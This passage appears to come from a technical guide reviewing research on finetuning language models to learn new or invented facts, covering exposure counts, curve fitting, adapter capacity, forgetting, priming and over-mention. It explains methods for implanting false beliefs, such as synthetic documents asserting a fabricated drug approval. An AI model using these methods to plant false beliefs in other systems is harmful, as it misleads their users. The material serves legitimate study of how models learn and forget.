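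Larger models generally need fewer exposures. Orhan's larger models could often recite a sentence after two exposures, and Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked better on larger models. Christoph and colleagues found that size helped with rare facts but made little difference for frequent ones. An experimenter who chooses the number of exposures using a small model will therefore probably overestimate how many a large one needs.

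The loss curves of Howard and Whitaker suggest that a higher learning rate also reduces the number of examples a fact needs. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's facts may have taken so many exposures partly because they used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues used. Orhan found that many learning rates gave similar results as long as the batch size changed with them. A very high rate can damage other knowledge, so using the fewest possible examples is not always best.

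The last factor is spacing. *When to Review* (2026) borrows a method from flashcard programs, which show a card again sooner if the learner got it wrong. During continued pretraining, the method uses the model's loss to estimate how well the model remembers each example, and schedules the next review based on that estimate. In tests on questions about Wikipedia and code, models trained this way kept old knowledge that ordinary training lost, and learned new facts at least as well. Some facts need more exposures than others, so giving every fact the same number is wasteful.

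### Finding the number for a new fact

No published count fits every case, so it is better to measure how many examples a fact needs with the model, kind of fact and settings one plans to use. This requires a set of similar facts, because a single fact gives too little data.

1. **Decide what to count.** To find how many distinct examples are necessary, keep the number of steps constant and vary the number of examples. To find how many exposures are necessary, keep the examples the same and vary the number of passes.
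2. **Train at several counts.** Multiply by a constant factor, for example 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and start from a fresh copy of the original model each time. Saving copies during one long run is cheaper, but if the learning rate falls over the run, a copy saved halfway is not the same as a run that ends there.
3. **Test each model** on the held-out questions and the control facts.
4. **Fit a curve** to the recall scores and solve it for the recall threshold.
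5. **Train once more** at the number found, and check that recall really reaches the threshold.

A logistic function of the logarithm of the count is a simple choice of curve. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and the logarithm fits the observation that each doubling of the count tends to matter about as much as the one before. If $R(n)$ is recall after $n$ examples, then

$$R(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \ln n)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{R(n)}{1 - R(n)} = a + b \ln n$$

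The second form is a straight line, with $b$ as its slope. For a threshold $R^*$, the required number of examples is

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{\ln\dfrac{R^*}{1 - R^*} - a}{b}\right)$$

Take an invented case in which recall is 30% after 4 examples and 70% after 16. The left side of the straight line is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 at 4 examples and +0.847 at 16. The slope $b$ is therefore 1.695/ln 4 = 1.222, and $a$ is −2.542. For a threshold of 90%, the left side has to be ln 9 = 2.197, so

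$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{2.197 + 2.542}{1.222}\right) \approx 48.3$$

The experimenter would need 49 examples, about three times as many as gave 70%.

This figure is very uncertain. Suppose each score comes from 100 questions about 20 facts, which in the earlier example carried as much information as about 33 independent questions. If the two scores come from different sets of facts, a 95% interval for the required number of examples runs from about 22 to 960. (This uses Fieller's method, a standard method for ratios of uncertain numbers.) Two training runs can therefore locate the threshold only roughly. Runs at 32, 64 and 128 examples would help much more than calculating the fit more precisely, because they would probably include the threshold.

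### When the extrapolation fails

The plain logistic curve approaches 100% recall if training goes on long enough, but in practice recall often levels off below that. Suppose recall of the invented facts above can never exceed 85%. A curve with that maximum passes through the same two points, 30% at 4 examples and 70% at 16, but never reaches the 90% threshold. The two curves differ clearly only at higher counts. At 64 examples, the plain curve predicts about 93% and the capped curve about 83%.

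If the floor $g$ and the ceiling $c$ are known, the curve can include them:

$$R(n) = g + \frac{c - g}{1 + e^{-(a + b \ln n)}}$$

With a floor of 4% and a ceiling of 91%, the invented scores imply that 90% recall takes about 160 examples instead of 49, because 90% is now almost at the ceiling. Lowering the threshold may then make more sense than tripling the training data.

When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on repeated statements of a fact, progress levelled off, and eight times as many steps did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact. A curve fitted to the early steps could have suggested that a few hundred more would be enough, but the model needed more varied data. If doubling the count twice brings no improvement, the examples need to change.

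The shape of the curve can also be wrong. Christoph and colleagues fitted a different function to their pretraining counts,

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1 + x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of occurrences, $L_0$ is an error rate that no amount of data removes, $x_0$ sets the starting point and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the model learns. For their best model, the fitted values were $L_0 = 0$, $x_0 = 0.88$ and $\alpha = 0.12$, which gives a score of 62% at 1,024 occurrences. But the model actually scored 85% on facts with at least that many. To average 85% on this curve, the facts would have to occur more than two million times each, which is hardly possible in a collection of five billion tokens. The frequent facts made up only about 3% of the test, so the rare ones largely determined the fit. A curve can describe most of the data well and still be badly wrong near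 the threshold.

Mixing easy and hard facts causes similar trouble. If half the facts take 5 exposures and the other half take 500, average recall will rise quickly to about 50% and stay there for a long time. Someone who stops at 20 exposures might conclude that recall has levelled off. The results of Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest splitting the facts by prior plausibility and fitting a curve to each group. They also recorded when the model first answered each fact correctly and analysed these times with survival analysis, a statistical method used in medical research. This method can include facts that the model never learned during the run, but the model may later forget a fact it once got right.

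Scores near the floor are little help in predicting where the rise will begin. With the documents of Slocum and colleagues, runs at 500 and 2,000 documents would often have shown almost no belief, so there would have been no rise to fit the logistic curve to. At least two of the counts should give recall between about 20% and 80%. The fitted number also applies only to the settings used, so it must be measured again for a new learning rate, batch size or model.

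Finally, training on as many examples as the curve indicates may do too much damage to the model's other knowledge. If the curve indicates 49 examples but control facts begin to change at 32, the experimenter should first try a lower learning rate or more varied texts.

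## Teaching many facts and keeping the earlier ones

When teaching a model hundreds of facts, the risk that new facts will damage earlier ones is a bigger problem than the capacity of the weights. In principle, even a very small LoRA can store a couple of hundred thousand simple facts, but a model taught twenty facts one after another can forget almost all of them.

### How much fits in the weights

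The usual unit for this is the bit. Picking one of $D$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a university chosen at random from a list of 300 is worth 8.2 bits. In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used this to count what a model knows about invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which comes to

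$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on facts about up to 20 million invented people, and calculated from the loss how many bits each model must have stored. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

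Rewriting each biography 40 times barely reduced how much the models could store, so varied examples don't require a larger model. Irrelevant text reduced it much more. When only one training token in eight came from the useful biographies, the models stored about 20 times less from them after 100 exposures, though only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

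Later studies measured capacity with random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained from scratch. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to finetuning:

| What they trained | Bits per trained parameter |
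|---|---|
| All weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 LoRA on that model | 3.40 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on that model | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on its attention layers only | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 |

The last figure was still rising when training stopped. An adapter on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as one of equal size on the attention layers, which supports the earlier advice to include the MLP layers.

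Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a commercial table of ten million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still memorise 95% of them. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and it also grew with more passes through the data, up to about 1,000. They estimated that memorising the 15 billion statements in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes would take a model with a trillion parameters, or about 67 per statement.

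They also found that learning a fact in both directions took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, so writing facts in both orders to avoid the reversal curse probably doubles the capacity they need.

### An estimate for a small LoRA

The rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million trained parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 2.3 million bits. That is enough for the details of about 48,000 invented people at 47.6 bits per person, or about 240,000 facts, not counting the pronoun. If the loss also counts the names, which Allen-Zhu and Li drew from 160 million combinations, the adapter has to store about 12 more bits per person, and the total falls to about 39,000 people. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a seven-billion-parameter model can store 80 million bits, enough for about 1.7 million people without their names.

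Real training stays far below these numbers, mainly because it is much shorter. To reach 2 bits per parameter, Tan and colleagues went through the data 160 times. They also ran a more ordinary finetuning job with secret eight-digit numbers planted in the data, each worth 26.4 bits. The adapter had stored 4.5 of those bits after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12 and 23.8 after 48. With 2.6 bits still missing after 48 exposures, the model has roughly a one in six chance of producing the whole number.

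Filling an adapter completely is also unwise. The 2-bit figure comes from a run in which the adapter received about twice the data it could hold and stored 51% of it. With half as much data, it stored 94% of it. When the data was several times the capacity, some runs stored nothing measurable.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, saw a similar collapse with much less data. They trained LoRAs of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to memorise between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of invented phone book entries or false facts. Recall fell sharply once the data passed a certain size, which was smaller for lower ranks. But 20,000 Llama tokens can contain at most about 340,000 bits, and a rank-2 LoRA on that model should hold about 10 million at 2 bits per parameter. The number of training steps was fixed, so the model also saw each entry fewer times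 when the phone book was larger. The collapse may therefore be due more to too little training than to a lack of room in the adapter.

A model's existing knowledge also makes memorising harder. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that a model guessing uniformly could encode in 704. By this measure, an adapter stores nothing until it has undone these wrong expectations. A fact like Zorvathine's melting behaviour is probably harder to store for a similar reason, because the model starts out expecting the opposite.

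None of these limits matters much for twenty facts, which contain a few thousand bits at most. If a model forgets them, lack of capacity is not the cause.

### How learning new people damages the old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked step by step how a model learned and forgot facts. They trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with six attributes per person. Every sentence gave the person's full name before the attribute, so the loss on the attribute measured how well the model had learned the facts about that person. The test sentences used wordings that did not appear in that person's training biographies.

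They compared the loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the best score possible for a model that knows how common each university or birthplace is but nothing about any individual. Learning went through three phases:

1. **General statistics.** The loss quickly fell to the baseline, as the model learned which answers were common.
2. **A plateau.** The loss then stayed there for a long time. With twice as many people, the plateau lasted almost twice as long.
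3. **Individual facts.** The model began to connect people with their own attributes, and accuracy rose from near zero.

During the plateau, the model's attention layers learn to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. Training on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards shortened the plateau and left the model with more knowledge at the end. A large pretrained model has presumably already learned to attend to names, so the third phase is the most relevant to finetuning.

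In that phase the model also started to give confident wrong answers about people it had never read about. It was less confident about them than about people it knew, but still much more confident than its lack of knowledge justified. This makes facts about new people harder to learn. A model that gives 300 universities equal probability has a loss of 5.7 on the right one. If it is instead sure of a wrong university and gives the right one a probability of 0.01%, the loss is 9.2, and training first has to correct the misplaced confidence.

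When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model did learn about the new people with longer training. Finetuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so the collapse came from training on new facts, not from further training itself.

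The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main effects in a small network with no attention layers. They conclude that the damage happens mostly in the MLP layers, where new associations between names and attributes disturb the stored ones.

Lu and colleagues found the same thing with real facts. One of their models memorised who wrote 76.1% of the books in its training set. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it got none of the books' authors right. When the order was reversed, the model forgot the longitudes and learned only 13.1% of the authors. All these models were small and trained on little except facts, so the numbers may be worse than for a large pretrained model. But the next experiment shows severe forgetting in a pretrained model as well.

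### Twenty facts in a row

When O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B their twenty invented facts in sequence, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA for each fact, merged it into the weights and moved on to the next. After the twentieth fact they tested retention, meaning how well the model could still use the first nineteen. The scores are averages over three runs, under strict grading and without the counterfactual questions:

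| How they taught every fact | Correct answers about facts 1 to 19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of facts, training on repeated statements gave 2.9% and training on varied examples gave 36.8%. The three forms of distillation did worse than the varied examples despite using the same 24 prompts per fact, so prompt variety can't explain the difference. Across fifteen combinations of data, training method and update type, those with a larger accuracy gap after one fact tended to have lower retention after twenty (rank correlation −0.68).

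Varied examples could help because they store each fact more firmly or because they do less damage to the facts already there. To separate the two, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training data for each part independently. They did this for 24 different first facts:

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
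| First fact as repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact, Zorvathine, by 37.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the first fact changed its retention by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. Varied examples therefore protect the first fact mainly when they are used for the facts taught after it.

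The wrong answers suggest why. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact. In these cases, 69% of the wrong answers contained content from a fact the model had learned later. Asked about Zorvathine, the model might describe another invented substance. It seems to have learned to give the latest sentence in response to almost any question of this kind. Varied examples make that shortcut less useful because the model has to give many different answers about the same subject.

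The forgotten facts mentioned earlier kept a median 69% of their gain in log-probability. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model still stored the facts but could no longer access them. The evidence is indirect because they measured one sentence per fact and did not show that the answers could be recovered.

General damage to the model explains only part of the forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues put untaught invented facts in the prompt, the original model answered 83.3% of application and composition questions correctly. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, the model still answered 73.9% correctly.

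They also tried O-LoRA, an existing method for keeping updates from interfering with one another. It adds a penalty that pushes each new LoRA to respond to different directions in the layer's input from earlier LoRAs. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without, a difference too small to establish a benefit. There was little overlap to remove, because the overlap without the penalty was already close to the value of about 0.006 expected for two random sets of 16 directions in a layer with 2,560 inputs.

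The experiment's main weakness is that it did not control how far each update moved the weights. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, probably because the repeated steps all push in a similar direction. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so some of the advantage of varied examples may come from smaller updates. Lowering the learning rate for the repeated statements until both kinds of data move the weights equally far would show how much of the advantage this explains.

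### Facts that survive ten thousand steps

An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), seems to conflict with this, as it found that some invented facts survive a great deal of later training. The researchers wrote five absurd paragraphs, including one in which mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. While finetuning Google's PaLM-8B to follow instructions, they inserted 200 rewordings of one paragraph into the training data, then stopped inserting them.

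The model could still predict the paragraph's unusual keywords 10,000 steps later. With only ten exposures, it could still predict some of them at that point. The effect appeared in PaLM models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters and in Google's open model Gemma-2B.

Sun and colleagues also wrote two other versions of each paragraph with the same keywords. One was ordinary text that contradicted nothing, and the other had its words in random order. The model forgot both much faster than the original. It is unclear why. It can't be only because surprising text produces a higher loss and therefore larger updates, since jumbled words are surprising too.

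O'Neill and colleagues' twenty facts also mostly contradicted common knowledge, and training on the whole sequence took only 480 steps with the basic settings. The type of fact and the amount of later training therefore don't explain why these facts disappeared so much faster, but two other differences probably do.

One difference between the experiments is how the model was tested. Sun and colleagues gave it the text leading up to each keyword and checked whether it predicted the next token, which is close to recitation. O'Neill and colleagues asked new questions and graded the answers strictly. Much of the learning survived in their experiment too when measured by the log-probability of the statement, their measure closest to Sun's.

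The other is what the model learned afterwards. Sun's later training used general instructions and language tasks, with no competing invented facts. The updates from the absurd paragraphs and from the instruction data pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). In the sequence of twenty, training on each later fact taught the model to answer the same kind of question with a new claim. The large effect of the later training data in O'Neill's experiment fits this explanation.

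Nobody has tested this directly with these facts. One could teach a model the Uranus paragraph, then train one copy on instructions and another on other absurd paragraphs, and score both on held-out questions as well as next-token prediction. Sun and colleagues used only five facts, so a larger set could also be used to check whether contradictory facts outlast ordinary ones.

### All at once, one at a time, or with replay

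If all the facts are available at the start, shuffling their examples into one training run is usually best. Then no fact comes last, and the model has to use the subject of each question to choose between the answers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught their 800 medical codes in a single run. O'Neill and colleagues tested only facts taught in sequence, so their results don't show how many of the nineteen earlier facts a shuffled run would have preserved.

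When facts arrive over time, one can retrain the original model on all the facts collected so far. At 24 steps per fact, doing this after each of twenty facts takes 24 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5,040 steps, compared with 480 for teaching them one at a time. This is practical for short examples and a small model. With thousands of facts, it makes more sense to collect new ones and retrain once a week or once a month.

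Replay is a compromise that mixes some examples of old facts into the training data for new ones. Sun and colleagues found that one exposure every 1,200 steps kept a model's next-token recall of a paragraph perfect while it trained on instructions. If this held for 200 facts together, replay would need one old example every six steps, or one training example in twelve with their batches of two. But they tested one fact at a time, and next-token recall is less demanding than answering questions. Competing facts will probably need more frequent replay, and the total amount of replay grows with the number of facts to protect. A schedule that reviews poorly remembered examples more often, like the one in *When to Review*, could reduce the amount needed.

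Replay may not prevent forgetting completely. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed data about people the model had already learned about into the finetuning data, the model ended with better knowledge of them, but that knowledge still dropped sharply at the start. Stopping after a few hundred steps could leave a model at its worst point. It is safer to test the old facts several times during the run and to continue until the model's recall of them has recovered.

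Teaching facts one at a time without replay is the riskiest choice. Anyone who has to do it, for example because the old training data are gone, should use varied examples for every new fact and test all the earlier facts after teaching it.

Separate LoRAs avoid overwriting altogether, because each group of facts gets its own adapter and the original weights stay the same. Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 LoRAs and compared them with one rank-32 LoRA with the same total number of parameters. The eight small adapters kept high accuracy while the large one was overloaded. However, they always switched on the right adapter for each question. In a second experiment, on questions about 15 research papers, a search program chose the adapter by comparing the question with the papers. It picked the wrong one often enough that the separate adapters could do worse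 than a single LoRA trained on all the papers.

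## Keeping a new fact from changing other answers

New facts can overwrite facts taught earlier, as Zucchet and colleagues saw with their invented people. Even a single new fact can change unrelated answers. After training on only the fact about Zorvathine, a model might say that chocolate melts when cooled, or recommend a Zorvathine saucepan to someone who asked for a soup recipe.

### Spillover and consequences

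A new fact should change some other answers. A model that has learned how Zorvathine melts should say that a Zorvathine pipe would fail in a Siberian winter. It should also mention an exception when asked whether all metals melt when heated. A change is spillover if someone who accepted the new fact would have no reason to make it.

Spillover takes several forms, and researchers have measured them in different ways:

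| What goes wrong | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact comes up where it doesn't belong | "Chocolate melts when cooled" | Probability of the fact's keyword in unrelated sentences, or the share of answers that mention the subject |
| Related beliefs move the wrong way or not at all | The model recommends Zorvathine for freezer shelves | Scores for statements that the fact makes more or less likely |
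| Answers about unrelated facts become wrong | The model no longer knows which metal is liquid at room temperature | Accuracy on questions it could answer before |
| The model gets worse at telling what is real | It accepts another invented metal as real | Probability of "real" compared with "fictional" |

A related belief that should change with the new fact but doesn't is a missing consequence rather than spillover. The same test should still cover it, because a method that prevents all change outside the training sentence will also prevent the wanted changes.

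### Priming

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studies how a new fact leaks into other sentences, an effect it calls "priming". Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 1,320 short texts for the study, each built around one of twelve keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts ranged from plain truths to scrambled words. Each text had its own training run, in which it filled one of the eight places in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data.

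One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The priming score measures this as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c_j)}$$

where $k$ is the keyword and $c_1, \ldots, c_J$ are unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the score averages ratios, it can look dramatic when little has happened. If "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% after one of ten openings and stays the same after the other nine, the score is 10.9, although the model will still almost never write the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from the model, and found that the keyword really did appear more often when the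 score was higher.

Of eight measures taken before training, including the length of the text and the model's loss on it, the best predictor of the score was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. Keywords caused priming when this probability was below about 0.1%, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and showing a model a text three times, once every 20 batches, was enough to produce it.

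In the earlier example, the model gave "cooled" a probability of 1% after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when". That is above the threshold, so this wording should cause little priming. A sentence ending "melts in the freezer" would probably be riskier. The threshold is worth checking, but it comes from only twelve keywords, so a wording that passes may still cause priming.

Priming was much weaker when the openings were on a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours. The link between surprise and priming was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

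Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know why surprising keywords spread more. One natural explanation is that the model's weights have to change more to make an unlikely word likely. Priming did increase together with memorisation over the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy is a stepping-stone rewrite, which changes the text so that related words lead up to the surprising keyword and make it less surprising. One of the original texts said that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewrite first says that the banana is bright red-orange instead of yellow, then calls the colour vermilion. For Zorvathine, one could lead up to the keyword "cooled" like this: "Most metals turn liquid in a furnace. Zorvathine does the opposite. It stays solid in the warmth and melts when cooled."

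Sun and colleagues applied this to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still memorised the original texts. Picking the worst cases exaggerates the improvement, because extreme scores tend to be lower when measured again. But plain rewording and added consequences reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, so the method itself probably helped.

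The second remedy, which the paper calls "ignore-topk", changes the weights after training. Let $\Delta_i$ be the total change in weight $i$ over the run. The final weight is

$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\text{before}} + m_i \Delta_i$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for the 8% of weights with the largest changes and 1 for the rest. In other words, the largest changes are undone. This cut the median priming score in PaLM-2 by 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen the prediction of Wikipedia text. Undoing only 4% of the changes had a mild effect.

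This result is strange because pruning an update usually means keeping its largest changes and discarding the rest. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, the model retained both the memorised text and the priming. The largest changes are therefore sufficient to store the text, but not necessary.

The evidence for both remedies is incomplete because the memorisation score measures how much more likely the keyword has become after the original text, which is close to measuring recitation. Anyone who prunes an update should therefore rerun the held-out questions afterwards.

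### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Training on new facts can also make a model give wrong answers that don't mention those facts. In 2024 this was one of the main arguments against finetuning as a way to teach facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues made this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Before finetuning, they sorted questions by how reliably the model could already answer them, from always to never. The model was slower to learn the answers it didn't know, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it already knew. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm. Ghosal and colleagues warned of the same danger that year and favoured finetuning on facts the model already knows.

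Neither early stopping nor training only on known facts helps someone who wants to teach a model new facts. Early stopping works because it ends training before the model has learned the unfamiliar facts, and a training set of known facts contains no new ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give more useful advice in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, where they examined which unfamiliar facts cause hallucinations. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and made some of them known to Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on their details. They then finetuned the model on questions. In the comparison run, all the questions were about known people. In the other runs, all the questions about one attribute, such as the university, were about unknown people.

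The test used known people who did not appear in the finetuning questions. Accuracy fell by more than half on the attribute whose finetuning questions were about unfamiliar people. Accuracy on the other three attributes also fell, but less than accuracy on real-world questions from Wikidata did. They probably suffered less because the finetuning data still included known people for each of them.

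The next experiment varied the share of unfamiliar people for one attribute from 5% to 100%. When the known people stayed in the data, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unfamiliar people dominated. Even a small number of unfamiliar people severely reduced accuracy when the known people were removed. So the overall share of new facts in the training data matters less than whether the data also includes familiar answers for each type of question.

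Dang and colleagues found a likely reason in the attention layers. As the share of unfamiliar people grew, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. Without using the name, the model can only base its answer on the rest of the question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the attention to names and substantially reduced wrong answers. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, and similarity of meaning mattered less.

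For Zorvathine, this suggests mixing in questions such as "What happens to tin when it is heated?", phrased like the questions about Zorvathine, and including some of them near the end of the run. The experimenter must keep these questions separate from the control facts. If tin appears in the training data, a correct answer about tin no longer shows that the model's other knowledge has survived.

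### Neighbouring beliefs

Models of different sizes can differ in how far a new fact spreads to related beliefs. The post *What happens when you train models on false facts* measures this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. Let $h$ be the list of numbers, called activations, that a middle layer produces for a statement. The probe gives the statement a score between 0 and 1,

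$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad w = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations for known true and false statements, and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The experiment trained Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters on synthetic documents about one of three false facts. For each fact, it also scored 20 statements that the fact should make more likely. A new dwarf planet, for example, makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. The table gives the average change in score:

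| False fact | 3B: the fact itself | 3B: related statements | 8B: the fact itself | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model updated related beliefs in all three cases, while the larger model did so in only one. But the larger model's unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same. The dwarf planet claim is weak evidence either way, because both models already gave it a score of at least 0.85 before training.

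Related beliefs changed even when the model was sure of them beforehand. Very low scores on related statements rose the most, and very high ones tended to fall. Some of this would be expected from any noisy score with a fixed range, although the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

The post also reports that training on a false fact makes the model distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. In the larger model, the gap between the average probe scores of plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a false fact, but stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on travel bookings or ordinary conversations with an assistant. Training on genuine mathematics problems also lowered it to 0.75, a drop of 0.13 compared with an average of 0.15 for the false facts, so an unusual subject or style may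 explain much of the effect. The groups of statements were also small, and a change in probe scores may not mean a change in the model's answers.

### Real or fictional

Nutter and colleagues devised a more direct test in 2026, and Sutradhar and Roger used it to compare their prompt-conditioned model with models finetuned on a single false fact. The test asks whether something is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and reads the probabilities of the next word. For a thing $e$,

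$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

Sutradhar and Roger averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They used 24 famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. Each was paired with a real thing of the same type, such as olivine for orrenite. The separation is the average $p(e)$ of the real things minus that of the fictional ones, which is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that can't.

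| Model | Separation from famous fiction | Separation from invented things | Average $p(e)$ of invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Finetuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned, many facts | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The finetuned models became much more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real. They still recognised real things, and the average for real minerals, rivers and companies in the invented set stayed between 0.946 and 0.963 in all the models. Training on thousands of documents that present something false as fact would plausibly make a model more likely to accept unfamiliar names. The prompt-conditioned model probably did better because its training data included ordinary chats and some true facts, and because a tag marked when to accept a claim.

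The damage did not show up on standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics) stayed within noise of the original model's. A few questions about invented things the model was not taught are therefore an easy and useful addition to any set of control facts. For example, a model that has learned about Zorvathine should still doubt that orrenite exists.

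### Over-mention after synthetic document finetuning

A model trained on tens of thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring it up. One false fact that Slocum and colleagues taught a model was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval in the United States. In one example, the model answered a general question about how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases by citing Relyvrio as an exemplary case.

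They measured over-mention with three sets of questions. The first was on closely related topics, the second on distantly related ones, and the third on unrelated topics but with words that might prompt the model to mention the subject. They counted any mention of the subject, whether the model gave the false version of the fact or the true one, and compared the rate with that of the original model.

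Combining the masked tag described earlier with as much ordinary web text as synthetic text worked best. Without these, nearly every training document is about Relyvrio, so the model can lower its loss by making the drug more likely to come up in any text. With them, the tag comes before text about Relyvrio, and the web text contains neither the tag nor the drug, so the model can do well on both by raising the subject only after the tag. Users never type the tag, so the model mostly doesn't bring up Relyvrio unprompted, but it can still use what it learned about the drug when somebody asks.

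Combining the tag with the web text reduced mentions of the subject most clearly on distantly related questions and had little effect on belief in the fact. The finetuned models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Using the tag without the web text increased the unneeded mentions again.

Slocum and colleagues also tried several alternatives:

- Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 strongly reduced over-mention, but it also weakened belief in the fact.
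- A penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities on web text, measured by the KL divergence, helped a small Qwen3 model with little loss of belief. The penalty needed a very large weight of 100 to 1,000, and it worked less well than the tag.
- Other kinds of masked opening, such as a summary of the document or its first third, also made the subject come up less, but some of them weakened belief.

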